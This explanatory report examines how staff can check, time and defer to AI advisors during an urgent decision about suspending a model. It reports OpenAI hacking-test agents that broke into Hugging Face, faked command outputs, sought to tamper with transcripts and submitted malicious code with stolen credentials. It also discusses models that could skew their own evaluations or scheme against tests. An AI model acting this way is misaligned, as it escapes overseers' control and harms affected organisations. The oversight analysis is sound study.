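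People who can't tell good advice from bad will accept some bad advice and reject some good advice. This could explain why these fact-checkers trusted the AI too little while the nurses and alien doctors trusted it too much. Suppose an AI gives yes-or-no advice and is right 90 times out of 100, and someone follows it 80 percent of the time, whether or not it is right. They will accept eight of the ten wrong recommendations and reject 18 of the 90 right ones. A study of only the ten wrong recommendations would find severe overreliance, although the person makes more errors by rejecting good advice.

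This person makes 26 mistakes, while the AI alone makes 10. To beat the AI, they have to reject more wrong recommendations than right ones. This becomes harder as the AI improves, because there are fewer errors to catch. Swaroop and colleagues note that in earlier studies, people with AI advice were usually less accurate than the AI alone. People were also less accurate than the AI in Si and colleagues' experiment, where those with ChatGPT's explanations were right 74 percent of the time and ChatGPT was right 78 percent of the time.

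Better models make it harder to justify keeping people involved. Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The best arrangement would still leave some statements to people, but far fewer, and would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. This estimate assumes that people would respond to the new model's probabilities as they did to the old one's.

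The staff can't directly apply this result to a breach. Agarwal and colleagues could make GPT-4o's estimates reliable because they had a database of about 42,000 statements with known answers. If the AI's raw score was 0.9 but only 80 percent of statements with that score were true, they could correct the estimate to 80 percent. The staff have no such database of suspected permission breaches by AI models, so they don't know whether an AI advisor that sounds 90 percent sure is right 90 percent of the time or 60 percent.

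### Which help for which decision?

The case for recommendations is stronger when people face many similar decisions, know how often the AI is right and would do badly without it. A clinic that sorts hundreds of patients a week can measure both the AI's accuracy and how well its staff do without it. The trauma experiment by Mastrianni and colleagues is consistent with this, since clinicians benefited from the AI only when it gave recommendations. Forbidding recommendations in such a setting could lead to deaths.

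Giving people evidence without a recommendation is better when the AI may often be wrong in ways nobody has measured, and the people deciding know enough to use the evidence. The Hanover result supports this, because pilots knew about the traffic problem from experience and mostly overlooked it when the tool recommended an airport. Leaving out the recommendation is also safer when a single bad mistake matters more than the average result. But the staff will probably make some decisions that a good recommendation would have improved.

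None of these experiments reproduces the staff's situation. The alien experiment had time pressure but no group that saw only evidence, while the Wikipedia experiment had such a group but no deadline. The pilot experiment tested both kinds of help on experts, but it had only eight pilots per version, and the scenario that revealed overreliance wasn't urgent. In all of these experiments, people decided alone, within minutes. Five colleagues with ten hours might catch one another's mistakes, or they might all defer to whoever trusts the AI most.

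A company can study how its own staff use AI help by running practice emergencies based on old incidents whose causes it knows. It could give every team the same logs and deadline, and give half of the teams an AI recommendation as well. The recommendation has to be wrong in some of the exercises, because otherwise the teams that followed it without thinking would look like the best ones.

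## How much of AI's speed is left when people check its work?

In the running example, the AI advisor can do the groundwork in half an hour, 60 times as fast as one person, who would need 30 hours. The staff still have to check the AI's work, judge the risk and choose what to do, so the decision as a whole speeds up by less than 60 times. Gene Amdahl, a computer architect, described the same kind of limit in 1967 for computers that split a job among many processors. If extra processors speed up only part of a job, the rest limits how fast the whole job can go.

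### The hours that stay with people

Amdahl's law can be adapted to an AI advisor. Let *j* be the share of the unaided work that people keep for themselves, and let the AI do the rest. Let *c* be the time people spend checking and repairing the AI's work and *g* the time the AI takes to run, both as shares of the time the delegated work would take without AI. Then:

speedup = 1 / (*j* + (1 − *j*)(*c* + *g*))

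Suppose one staff member does everything alone. The groundwork takes 30 hours, judging the risk takes four and choosing takes two, for a total of 36. Under confinement, the staff member still does the judging and choosing, which take six of the 36 hours, so *j* is one-sixth. Checking the AI's groundwork takes about six hours and repairing it takes another 1.5, for a total of 7.5 hours, a quarter of the time the groundwork would take by hand. The AI runs for half an hour, so the whole job takes 14 hours and the speedup is about 2.6.

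A faster AI would hardly help, because the job would still take 13.5 hours even if the AI answered instantly. Halving the checking time would save almost four hours. If the AI were instant and checking took no time, the six hours of judging and choosing would remain, so the speedup can never exceed a factor of six.

The staff member could instead accept everything the AI produces, including its recommendation, after reading it for half an hour. That takes one hour in total, a speedup of 36, compared with 2.6 from confining the AI to checkable tasks. These ratios exaggerate the difference in time saved. Accepting everything saves 35 hours, and confinement saves 22, or 63 percent as much. The other 13 hours go to a proper check and a person's own judgment of the risk.

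By this formula, people would finish sooner by doing the work themselves if *c* and *g* add up to more than 1. The formula doesn't include the time people spend writing instructions, which can be considerable for a specified analysis. One hour of writing instructions would raise the total to 15 hours and lower the speedup to 2.4.

### Five people and a ten-hour deadline

Without AI, the five staff members need 12 hours, half of them for judging the risk and choosing together. Under confinement, the AI runs for half an hour, the staff take an hour and a half to check its work between them, and judging and choosing still take six hours, for a total of eight. The speedup is only 1.5 because the work they keep takes half of the original 12 hours rather than a sixth, and it could not exceed two even if running the AI and checking its work took no time.

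| Plan | One person | Five people |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 36 hours | 12 hours |
| People do the groundwork, the AI judges the risk, people choose | 32 hours | 8 hours |
| Confinement | 14 hours | 8 hours |
| Confinement with an instant AI and free checking | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| The AI does the groundwork, which people check, and also judges the risk; people choose | 10 hours | 4 hours |
| People accept everything after reading for half an hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |

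A modest speedup is enough to meet a ten-hour deadline with two hours to spare, which gives the staff ten person-hours for extra checking. They could use that time to check whether each of the summary's 60 citations represents its source fairly, instead of only a few. They would meet the deadline as long as checking took no more than 58 percent of the time needed to do the groundwork by hand.

With a five-hour deadline, confining the AI to checkable tasks would make the staff three hours late, and an hour and a half late even if checking took no time. They could meet the deadline by letting the AI judge the overall risk, a plan that takes four hours in all. So the restriction has little downside when the deadline is ten hours, but at five hours it rules out the only plan that includes any checking and finishes on time, unless people shorten their own deliberation.

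### Ninety times as fast, before review

The best-known estimate of how long it takes to review AI work comes from OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which tested AI models on tasks from 44 occupations, including compliance officers and film editors. On the 220 tasks analyzed for speed, human experts took an average of 404 minutes. GPT-5 took roughly four and a half minutes, which is about 90 times as fast.

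Other experts then took an average of 109 minutes to assess each result, and rated GPT-5's work better than the human expert's 39 percent of the time. Suppose someone asks GPT-5 once, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand in the other 61 percent of cases. This takes 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes on average, so GPT-5 makes them only 1.12 times as fast. If they keep asking for new versions until one is good enough, they are 1.39 times as fast.

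| Model | Rated better than the expert | Speed before review | Speedup with one try | Speedup with repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 | 1.39 |

The fastest model, GPT-4o, was the least useful. People who used it would have taken longer than people working without AI, and more than twice as long if they kept asking for new versions.

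The assumption that people redo every result that doesn't beat an expert's is pessimistic. When further experts rated a sample of GPT-5's losing results, their most common verdict was that the work was usable but weaker than the human's. They rated about 29 percent of these results bad or catastrophic. If people redid only that share, GPT-5 would make them about 2.2 times as fast.

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates how much this assumption could matter. If repairing a bad result took no time, the average task would take 4.5 minutes of AI time and 109 minutes of review, a speedup of 3.56. This is the largest speedup GPT-5 could achieve while people review everything it produces, however good its work is. The bound uses the same formula, with *j* at zero and *c* at 27 percent. Lijo, an independent researcher who works on AI software, wrote this October 2026 preprint with substantial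 help from Claude, but anyone can redo the arithmetic.

Newer models are much closer to this limit. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, GPT-5.5 did at least as well as the human expert on 84.9 percent of GDPval tasks, compared with 47.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original study. If matching the expert is good enough, and GPT-5.5 takes as long to run and review as GPT-5 did, one try gives a speedup of 2.3 and repeated tries give 3.0. Better models can add little more speed unless reviewing gets faster too.

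The newest models may not be better at this kind of work. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found in September that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on the company's version of GDPval. The scores work like chess ratings, so evaluators would prefer the older model's work about 56 percent of the time. The scores can't be converted into the percentages that OpenAI reports.

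The 109 minutes is how long grading took, which may differ a lot from the time a careful user would need. Graders compared at least two pieces of work, which takes longer than reading one. They also had to learn about a task they hadn't set, and the figure counts only the first time each grader saw a task. But they only had to say which result was better, not find every error. Two graders agreed 71 percent of the time, so reviewers may often be wrong even after nearly two hours.

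Nobody measured how many errors remained after review, and the experts' 404 minutes were self-reported. The tasks also came with complete instructions, which someone would have to write first in an emergency. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues made the instructions vaguer.

### Where the saved hours went

The British government paid for a direct comparison of people working with and without AI, on work much like the staff's. In *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review* (Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues, 2025), two junior researchers with similar experience and identical instructions reviewed the evidence on how new technology affects British productivity. Only one of them could use AI tools.

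| Stage | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for studies | 23 hours | 16 hours |
| Selecting studies | 10 hours | 14 hours |
| Analyzing studies | 34 hours | 15 hours |
| Combining the findings | 32.5 hours | 18.5 hours |
| Revising the report | 18.25 hours | 27 hours |
| Total | 117.75 hours | 90.5 hours |

The researcher with AI analyzed the studies and combined the findings in half the time it took without AI. Searching was also faster, even including four hours spent choosing tools. These three stages saved 40 hours, but selection and revision took almost 13 hours longer, which cancelled nearly a third of the saving. Officials had judged the first AI-assisted draft weaker than the one written without AI, and it needed more work. Overall, the work was 1.3 times as fast with AI.

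The two finished reviews were similar in quality, although they had only four studies in common. Each condition had one researcher, so the difference in time could reflect the people as much as the tools, and the tools date from early 2024. Still, much of the extra work came after the first draft, so a team that measured time only up to that draft would have reported a much larger speedup.

People who use AI can also misjudge how much time it saves them. In a METR experiment, 16 experienced software developers working on 246 tasks took 19 percent longer when they could use early-2025 AI tools. Lijo notes that they misjudged their own speedup by about 40 percentage points. In a later METR study, returning developers took about 18 percent less time with AI, but there were only nine of them, and METR warned that the sample may have been unrepresentative. A company that wants to know how much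 time its AI advisor saves should time a few practice exercises instead of asking its staff.

### What an unchecked error costs

Lijo's title refers to Frank Gilbreth, an efficiency engineer who tried shaving with two razors at once. This saved him 44 seconds, but one morning he cut himself and spent two minutes bandaging his throat. Similarly, someone who skips checking an AI's work may have only shifted work to whoever finds the mistake.

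Lijo proposes dividing the time an AI saves by the increase in errors that get through. The result is how long an error can take to fix before using the AI stops being worthwhile. He applies this to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave management consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5 percent of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some training in how to use it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60 percent of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per 100, so GPT-4 was worth using only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to fix.

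In the running example, a person who accepts everything the AI says finishes 13 hours sooner than one who follows confinement. If accepting everything makes a wrong decision 5 percentage points more likely, it is worthwhile only if a wrong decision does less harm than losing 13 / 0.05, or 260, hours of work. Cutting off customers for no reason could easily do more harm than that, and so could leaving a dangerous model running. But if accepting everything makes a wrong decision no more likely, it is the better choice however harmful a wrong decision would be. Which case applies is unknown, because nobody has measured how often each plan leads to a wrong decision.

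### How long should people check?

Lijo also works out how much checking is worthwhile. In his example, if there is an error, a checker takes five minutes on average to find it, with a 63 percent chance of finding it within five minutes and an 86 percent chance within ten. Repairing the error takes ten minutes, but missing it loses 600 minutes.

At the start of the check, each minute has roughly a one-in-five chance of revealing an error if there is one. Finding the error saves 590 minutes, so each of those minutes saves an average of 590 / 5, or 118 minutes, multiplied by the chance that the draft contains an error. Checking therefore saves more time than it takes when the chance of an error is above 1 in 118, or about 0.85 percent.

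For an AI with a higher error rate than that, the best plan is to keep checking until the chance that an error gets through has fallen to 0.85 percent. Because checking stops at the same risk however bad the draft was, a better AI in this model makes the work faster but not more accurate, until it is good enough that people can skip the checking. Cutting its error rate from 30 percent to 3 percent saves about 11.5 minutes of checking per draft but doesn't change how many errors get through.

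Trusting an AI too much wastes more time than trusting it too little. Suppose an AI's real error rate is 20 percent. Someone who thinks it is 2 percent spends about 12 minutes less on each draft and so appears more productive, but loses 33.5 minutes per draft overall once the extra errors are counted. Someone who thinks an AI's error rate is ten times higher than it is loses only about seven minutes. By the 3/*q* rule, people would need about 350 checked drafts in a row without an error before they could be confident that an AI's error rate is below 0.85 percent.

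The model assumes that a draft has at most one important error and that further checking always has the same chance of finding it. When Lijo tried other assumptions about how people find errors, the simple results about checking time no longer held, but trusting the AI too much still never made people slower or more accurate.

With these figures, checking an overall judgment is never worth the time. The staff would have to redo the AI's risk assessment, which takes 20 person-hours, or 1,200 minutes. Even if the AI were certain to be wrong, the loss from its error would be only 600 minutes.

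### When every minute costs ten times as much

Lijo's model has no deadline, but it can be extended to urgent decisions. The following is an inference from his model, not one of his results. Suppose each minute spent on checking or repair now does as much harm as ten ordinary minutes, while an escaped error still does as much harm as 600. Catching an error then saves the equivalent of 500 ordinary minutes (600 minus 100 for the repair), and looking for one uses 50 on average. Checking is worthwhile only if the chance of an error is above 10 percent.

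| Chance that the draft has an error | Best checking time, ordinary case | Errors that escape | Best checking time when minutes cost ten times as much | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% | None | 0.5% |
| 2% | 4 minutes | 0.85% | None | 2% |
| 10% | 12 minutes | 0.85% | None | 10% |
| 30% | 18 minutes | 0.85% | 5 minutes | 10% |

The delay from checking is an argument against a strict rule that people must check everything. If a patient is bleeding and the AI is wrong one time in 50, spending four minutes checking its summary could do more harm than the errors the check would prevent.

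But mistakes often do more harm in an emergency too. If an escaped error also does ten times as much harm, equivalent to 6,000 minutes, the threshold falls back to 0.85 percent and people should check for as long as they would on a quiet day. Urgency justifies less checking only if it increases the harm from delay by a larger factor than the harm from a mistake.

The staff also have less reason to hurry than they might feel. They have ten hours and finish in eight under confinement, so another half hour of checking does almost no harm. Checking longer becomes harmful only if it makes them miss the deadline or if the model is doing damage while they wait. The experiments on time pressure showed that people may start to accept bad advice long before either happens.

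### More output, more checking

An AI advisor can easily read ten times as many logs as the staff asked for. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models how such an increase in the size of a job affects the people involved. It divides a person's work with an AI into telling the AI what to do, splitting the job into parts, checking the results and correcting errors, and assumes that each of these grows in proportion to the size of the job. Under this assumption, better AI reduces the human effort per unit of work, but a job twice as large still takes twice the effort unless the AI can do it without any human involvement.

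In the running example, the AI would need another half hour to produce twice as much groundwork, and the staff would need another 7.5 person-hours to check it. Five people would take an hour and a half to do that checking, so the extra work would use up both of their spare hours.

Liang admits that his main result is little more than bookkeeping, because he assumes that every part of the work grows with the job. He says the result could fail if, for example, a program that tests every output kept checking time constant, or if an AI learned what people wanted as it worked and needed fewer and fewer instructions. Such test programs already exist for some tasks. A program that matches quotations against their sources takes staff no longer to run on 600 quotations than on 60, although they still have to compare the quotations with the claims.

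One software company illustrates what can happen when AI produces work faster than people can check it. Its programmers propose code changes in pull requests, which a colleague normally reviews before the code is merged. In June 2025, the chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and found that the company had reached the goal by April 2026.

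By then the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so each reviewer's load had doubled. People reviewed 68 percent of pull requests, down from 89 percent, while AI reviewed 84 percent, up from about 19 percent. People also reviewed less thoroughly. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent, and the typical reviewer approved about twice as many without comment.

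Slower review offset some of AI's speed. After the first human review, AI-written pull requests took about 20 percent longer to merge than other pull requests of the same size by the same author in the same month.

The quality results are the strongest argument for checking less. The company didn't have to reverse a larger share of its changes, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But He and colleagues point out that these measures would miss many defects, outages and pieces of code that are hard to maintain. Software teams can also test a change automatically and reverse it if it causes trouble. The staff can lift a suspension, but they can't undo what a dangerous model did while they left it running.

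The study is also a warning that confinement can fail in practice. Even if managers require people to check the AI's work, the checks can turn into quick approvals, especially if managers measure only how much gets finished. The staff should therefore set a limit on what the AI delivers, for example 60 citations and five analyses, before they see how much it could produce.

### Can a second AI do the checking?

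An AI reviewer, a system that checks another AI's work, could cut checking time from hours to minutes. How much this helps depends on what people do with its findings. If it points to a mistake that people can confirm by opening a log, their own check takes less time. In Lijo's example, suppose a reviewer's pointers cut the average time to find an error from five minutes to one. For a draft with a 10 percent chance of an error, the best checking time would fall from 12 minutes to four, and the share of errors that escape would fall from 0.85 to 0.17 percent.

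This works only if the reviewer's pointers are good. If it finds nothing, people still have to do their own check.

Lijo tested how an AI reviewer behaves when it is wrong about how reliable a draft is. Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote short briefs with nine financial figures from company filings, and Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed the briefs and could look up the true figures one at a time, so a full check took nine lookups. Its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours, which made a full check worthwhile if the error rate was above 4.5 percent.

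When Lijo told the reviewer the real error rate, 30 percent, it looked up figures in all 40 briefs and no wrong figure got through. When he told it the rate was 3 percent, it looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 briefs, and a wrong figure got through in 9 of the 40. Based on the time values in its instructions, this saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes per brief to errors.

The reviewer caught every wrong figure it looked up, and missed errors only because it looked up fewer figures. Telling it to treat the stated error rate as unverified made little difference, because in 26 of 40 reviews it called the rate unverified and then checked nothing. People who use an AI reviewer should therefore tell it which items to check instead of letting it decide how much to check, and should keep claims about the first AI's reliability out of the reviewer's instructions.

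The experiment used one reviewer, planted errors and a single kind of task, so other AI reviewers may behave differently. It also showed that AI review can waste time. Haiku made no mistakes of its own in 140 briefs. When Sonnet reviewed 20 of them without being told an error rate, it checked every line and corrected nothing. Having Haiku write and Sonnet review cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet write the briefs alone.

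Reviewing a scientific paper takes more judgment than checking financial figures, which have right answers that a reviewer can look up. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. When AI reviewers raised a point that no human had, it was correct 81.8 percent of the time, which makes them a useful addition to human reviewers. But a panel of three AI reviewers made only 46 percent of the specific criticisms that human reviewers made. AI reviewers also repeated one another's criticisms about 21 percent of the time, compared with 3.4 percent for humans, so a second or third AI reviewer adds less than a second or third person would.

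AAAI, a large AI conference, added AI reviews to its human ones for its 2026 meeting and surveyed authors and reviewers about them. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that respondents rated the AI reviews as more thorough than the human ones, and that 53.9 percent found them useful. But 49.4 percent thought the AI had missed points that a human would probably have caught, and 14 percent disagreed.

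This favors having the staff run an AI reviewer on all of the first AI's work as soon as it finishes. The review takes a few minutes, and the staff can start by checking whatever it flags. They should still check the items the decision depends on, even if the reviewer finds nothing wrong with them.

### Would more people help?

The company could also add more checkers. Ten checkers would finish the 7.5 person-hours of checking in 45 minutes instead of 90, so the decision would take seven and a quarter hours instead of eight. Thirty checkers would finish in 15 minutes, which would save only another half hour.

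Extra checkers need instructions, and somebody has to combine their findings. If each of five extra checkers takes up nine minutes of the team's time, the 45 minutes are gone. Liang argues that this gets worse as AI improves, because each person working with AI produces more work that the others have to integrate with their own. In his example, the fastest team for a large job has 100 people without AI, but 18 with an AI that makes each person ten times as productive. The smaller team finishes only 1.8 times as fast. These figures depend on the coordination overhead Liang chose for the example, so they illustrate the direction of the effect but don't estimate its size.

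A few well-chosen people can still help more than one would expect from the arithmetic. They might include an engineer who knows the permission system, or someone from outside the team who is less likely to share its assumptions. The company could give them access to the logs and a short explanation of the system before an emergency, so that they already have both when it happens.

The five staff members spend four hours judging the risk and two hours choosing, and neither AI reviewers nor extra people shorten that time. If they had a five-hour deadline, the AI would take half an hour, checking its work 90 minutes and the choice two hours, which would leave one hour to judge the risk. They would have to decide whether their own hurried judgment is better than an AI judgment they can't check.

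## When do decision makers accept AI judgments they cannot check, and when should they?

AI companies and the people who investigate them already rely on AI work that nobody has fully checked. They do so mostly because they lack time, not because anyone has shown that the AI is trustworthy.

In February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 with a system card, a report on the company's tests of the model. In it, Anthropic disclosed that its staff had used the model extensively to debug the software that tested it, analyze the results and fix problems under time pressure. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model, one with aims its developers didn't intend, could use such work to influence its own test results. It also warned that hurried teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

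Anthropic didn't think this was a significant risk with Opus 4.6, because it believed its training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals and it had found no evidence of such goals in this one. The second reason is partly circular if Anthropic ran any of its tests for such goals on software the model had debugged. Repeating a few important tests on code the model had never touched would give better evidence.

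The blogger thezvi quotes the AI policy analyst Peter Wildeford in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Wildeford credited Anthropic with publishing more than most companies would, but he argued that transparency can't replace oversight and called for independent evaluators with real authority.

### Three people and 1,300 transcripts

Independent evaluators can run short of time too. In July 2026, agents from OpenAI, which had been testing their hacking skills, broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research study what the agents had done and why. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

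Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). At 250 words a minute, a person needs about 50 hours to read a million tokens. Even if the transcripts averaged a million tokens each, three people reading full time would need more than ten years to read them all.

The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. They checked some kinds of work much better than others.

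| Task | What the AI did | What people checked |
|---|---|---|
| Finding 12 kinds of behavior, such as deceiving people | Searched every transcript and rated the passages it found | Selected passages, with little time for the results of three searches |
| Working out when each action happened | Helped write a program that estimated the times | The program's estimates against times they already knew |
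| Finding out who wrote each message | Looked for the authors of 100 random messages | Whether the transcripts covered most of the activity |
| Sorting messages by type | Wrote most of the sorting rules | The general design, but not every detail |
| Describing what individual agents did | Chose and summarized the examples | Some examples, but not always the full context |

Comparing the program's time estimates with times the investigators already knew was a good test. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, although the worst was about nine hours off, so people could trust most of them without reading the transcripts.

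A small sample also showed that much of the evidence was missing. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts. The investigators picked 15 messages about the attack and could find the author of only three in those transcripts. OpenAI later estimated that this first set covered roughly 30 percent of the activity, and supplied a much larger one. In the final set, the investigators' agents identified the likely author of 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages.

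The descriptions of what agents did and why were much harder to check. The AI wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and many messages made no sense without a lot of context. Wijk and colleagues write that they "had to defer to these agents to a substantial extent." They caught some errors only after a while. One AI agent left out a large amount of data from an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

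The first search for deception also missed that some of the hackers had faked the results of their own commands, which a later search found in at least 96 transcripts. Some results depended on definitions, as the session count did in the running example. One search found that at least 20 percent of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria had put the share at around 50 percent.

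The investigators also had a reason to doubt the AI's loyalty. About 5 percent of the agents involved in the attack were GPT-5.6 Sol, so it was partly investigating copies of itself. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out. They found that it often accepted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about.

One agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The first AI reviewer's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second reviewer using the same model made the mistake worse by suggesting that the first might have made the behavior sound too worrying, because the other agents on the message board had approved it.

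Wijk and colleagues think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the AI's errors, but that nobody could have done a similar investigation in the same time without AI. Using AI was reasonable here because the investigators didn't have to decide within hours whether to shut anything down, and they told readers which conclusions were weak.

### OpenAI acted on simpler evidence

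OpenAI's staff made some urgent decisions badly without being persuaded by an AI. On June 27, an alarm led responders to agents that were using a store of software packages to exchange messages and get into other parts of the network. According to OpenAI, the on-call staff advised that stopping the test wasn't necessary.

The agents' activity made the store unavailable on July 4. Staff took it offline the next day, blocked the weaknesses they had found, and restarted the hacking tests on July 7. On July 8, agents found a new way to exchange messages and exploited another weakness to reach the internet. By July 11, they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI now says some of the early signs could have triggered an earlier response. So leaving a judgment to people doesn't guarantee that they'll judge well.

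The decision on July 20 went better. While investigating another alarm, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. They contacted Hugging Face, which confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own break-in. The two companies could match the credentials without understanding the agents' motives or reading a thousand transcripts.

In the first hours of that day, responders disabled 311 parts of the package store and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. OpenAI also blocked the hacking test from running and cut the research environment's network access. By July 25, four days before Wijk and colleagues began work, it had stopped all training and use of the main model involved. OpenAI's account of this initial response doesn't make clear how much of the log reading people did and how much AI did.

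The company needed to know whether its agents were involved, which it could check. It was much harder to determine why the agents did it and whether they would do something worse, but those questions could wait. Before a team accepts an AI judgment it can't check, it should look for a narrower question whose answer it can check and would settle what to do next.

### Why people may have to defer

Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, had already argued that people will not be able to avoid deferring to AI for long. In the February 2026 Redwood Research essay on the subject, he expects that AI systems about as capable as top human experts might work more than 30 times as fast as people. At that speed, an AI could do 300 hours of thinking during the staff's ten-hour emergency. An AI developer that waited for people to check every decision would fall behind one that didn't.

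Greenblatt also thinks that once AI systems are capable enough, people will no longer be able to prevent a hostile AI from doing serious damage. Checking its work would then provide little safety, even if people had time to do it.

He thinks people should defer to a capable AI only if it is not scheming and is good at messy work on which it gets little feedback, such as planning for risks that have never occurred. It must also try as hard at that work as it does at tasks people can grade. He suggests that a reasonable target is an AI whose judgment and safety research match those of top human experts, and which stays trustworthy through the equivalent of years of work.

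He would defer to an AI only slightly more capable than it needs to be. A more capable AI might give better advice, but it would be harder to supervise and more likely to be scheming. The first AI wouldn't have to be perfect, because part of its job would be to make later systems more trustworthy.

To find out whether an AI is ready, developers would first have to rule out problems that make tests misleading, such as scheming, tampered training data or an AI that behaves differently when it detects a test. They would then test how well it does hard-to-check work. Greenblatt accepts that some of these tests must show that good behavior carries over to work people could never check, which is the weakest part of his plan.

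He guesses that, after a good start, the AI systems would have a better than 90 percent chance of managing the risks with only about a month's lead over outside dangers. That estimate is little help in judging a rushed handover, because it assumes the start went well. He would much rather buy more time than defer to the AI systems in a rush.

### Keeping the strategic choices

Greenblatt expects partial deference to matter well before full deference. If an AI were trustworthy at everything except strategy, people could make the strategic choices until a later AI was good enough to make them. For example, they might let an AI do safety research without checking each result, but decide for themselves when to build a more capable model. He thinks they should eventually hand over those choices too, because human thinking would be too slow.

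In Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, the best arrangement divided the work by the AI's confidence rather than by task. This made sense because they knew how often the AI's confident answers were right. Dividing the work by task is easier when nobody has such a record, but it protects people less than it seems to. If an AI wrongly concludes that a new model is safe, people will probably make a bad decision about whether to build it, even though the decision is still theirs. Selective evidence from the AI can also steer their decision.

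Greenblatt's argument from competition is also weaker for a company facing a single emergency, because it won't lose customers to competitors by spending an extra two hours deciding whether to suspend a model. His argument from scale is stronger, as his own investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows. A company that runs thousands of agents at once may be unable to understand an incident without AI.

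### Passing trust from one AI to the next

An earlier proposal would build trust in steps. Developers would train an AI to work like a top human expert for three months and check it as thoroughly as they could. That AI would then build and test one that could work for six months, which would build and test one that could work for a year, and so on. Each AI would have to judge only a successor slightly more capable than itself.

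Small risks can add up. Getting from three months to 16 years takes six doublings. If each new AI had a 95 percent chance of being trustworthy, the chance that all six were trustworthy would be only about 74 percent. Supporters reply that trustworthy AIs would look for such failures and repair them, perhaps by training several successors that tend to fail in different ways and having them check one another.

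Critics doubt the first step would work. If people can't tell good arguments about AI safety from bad ones, they may reward the AI for being convincing. If they catch it planning to deceive them and train it to stop, it may only learn to hide its plans.

Supporters would discard an AI that fails a test for deception and train a new one by a different method. This is better than training an AI to pass the test, but developers who keep trying until one passes could still end up with an AI that deceives in a way the test misses. Some supporters agree that getting an honest first AI is most of the problem people have to solve. Under the proposal, people have less to verify, but they must still verify the first AI before relying on the rest.

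### How much doubt is too much?

Deferring to an AI requires trust in work that people can't check, and an emergency is a poor time to establish that trust. Greenblatt expects people to need at least a few months to prepare for deference, and the staff in the running example can't run his tests in an afternoon.

Suppose decision makers would choose correctly 70 percent of the time after a hurried discussion, and 80 percent of the time if they followed an honest AI. Let *s* be the chance that the AI is trying to mislead them, and assume that it always succeeds if it tries. If they defer to the AI, they choose correctly 0.8(1 − *s*) of the time, so deferring is better than discussion only if *s* is below 12.5 percent.

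| Staff are right without the AI's judgment | An honest AI is right | Deferring is better if the chance of a misleading AI is below |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 12.5% |
| 70% | 95% | 26% |
| 50% | 80% | 37.5% |
| 50% | 95% | 47% |

The last two rows give the strongest argument for deference. If people would do no better than a coin toss, following a fairly doubtful AI can improve their chances. But the calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful, and a misleading AI might save its bad advice for the decisions where a mistake would do the most damage. The staff also can't measure any of these percentages during the emergency.

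### Four ways to handle a five-hour deadline

If the staff had five hours instead of ten, they would have only one hour to judge the risk. Four arrangements could help them avoid having to choose between rushing that judgment and trusting the AI without checking it.

| Arrangement | What it does | Main cost | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test searches and analyses in advance | Shortens checking on the day | Regular upkeep | An inference from ordinary software testing |
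| Agree on thresholds in advance | Replaces some judgment with a count | False alarms and missed cases | Anthropic's thresholds for model risks; using them within hours is an inference |
| Take a reversible holding action | Buys time | Interrupted service | OpenAI's response and its new plans |
| Let unchecked AI warnings justify caution but never permission | Uses warnings without relying on reassurance | Ignores correct reassurance | An inference from the unequal harm of the two mistakes |

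### Test the tools on a quiet day

Before an emergency, the company can write the log queries it is most likely to need, test them on small logs with known answers, and save a list of the folders to search. If this cut the checking and repair from 7.5 person-hours to 2.5, the five staff members would finish in 30 minutes instead of 90, leaving them two hours to judge the risk instead of one.

Someone has to repeat the tests whenever the log format or permission system changes. The prepared queries also won't help much in an emergency the company didn't foresee, and staff may be tempted to answer the question they prepared for instead of the one they face.

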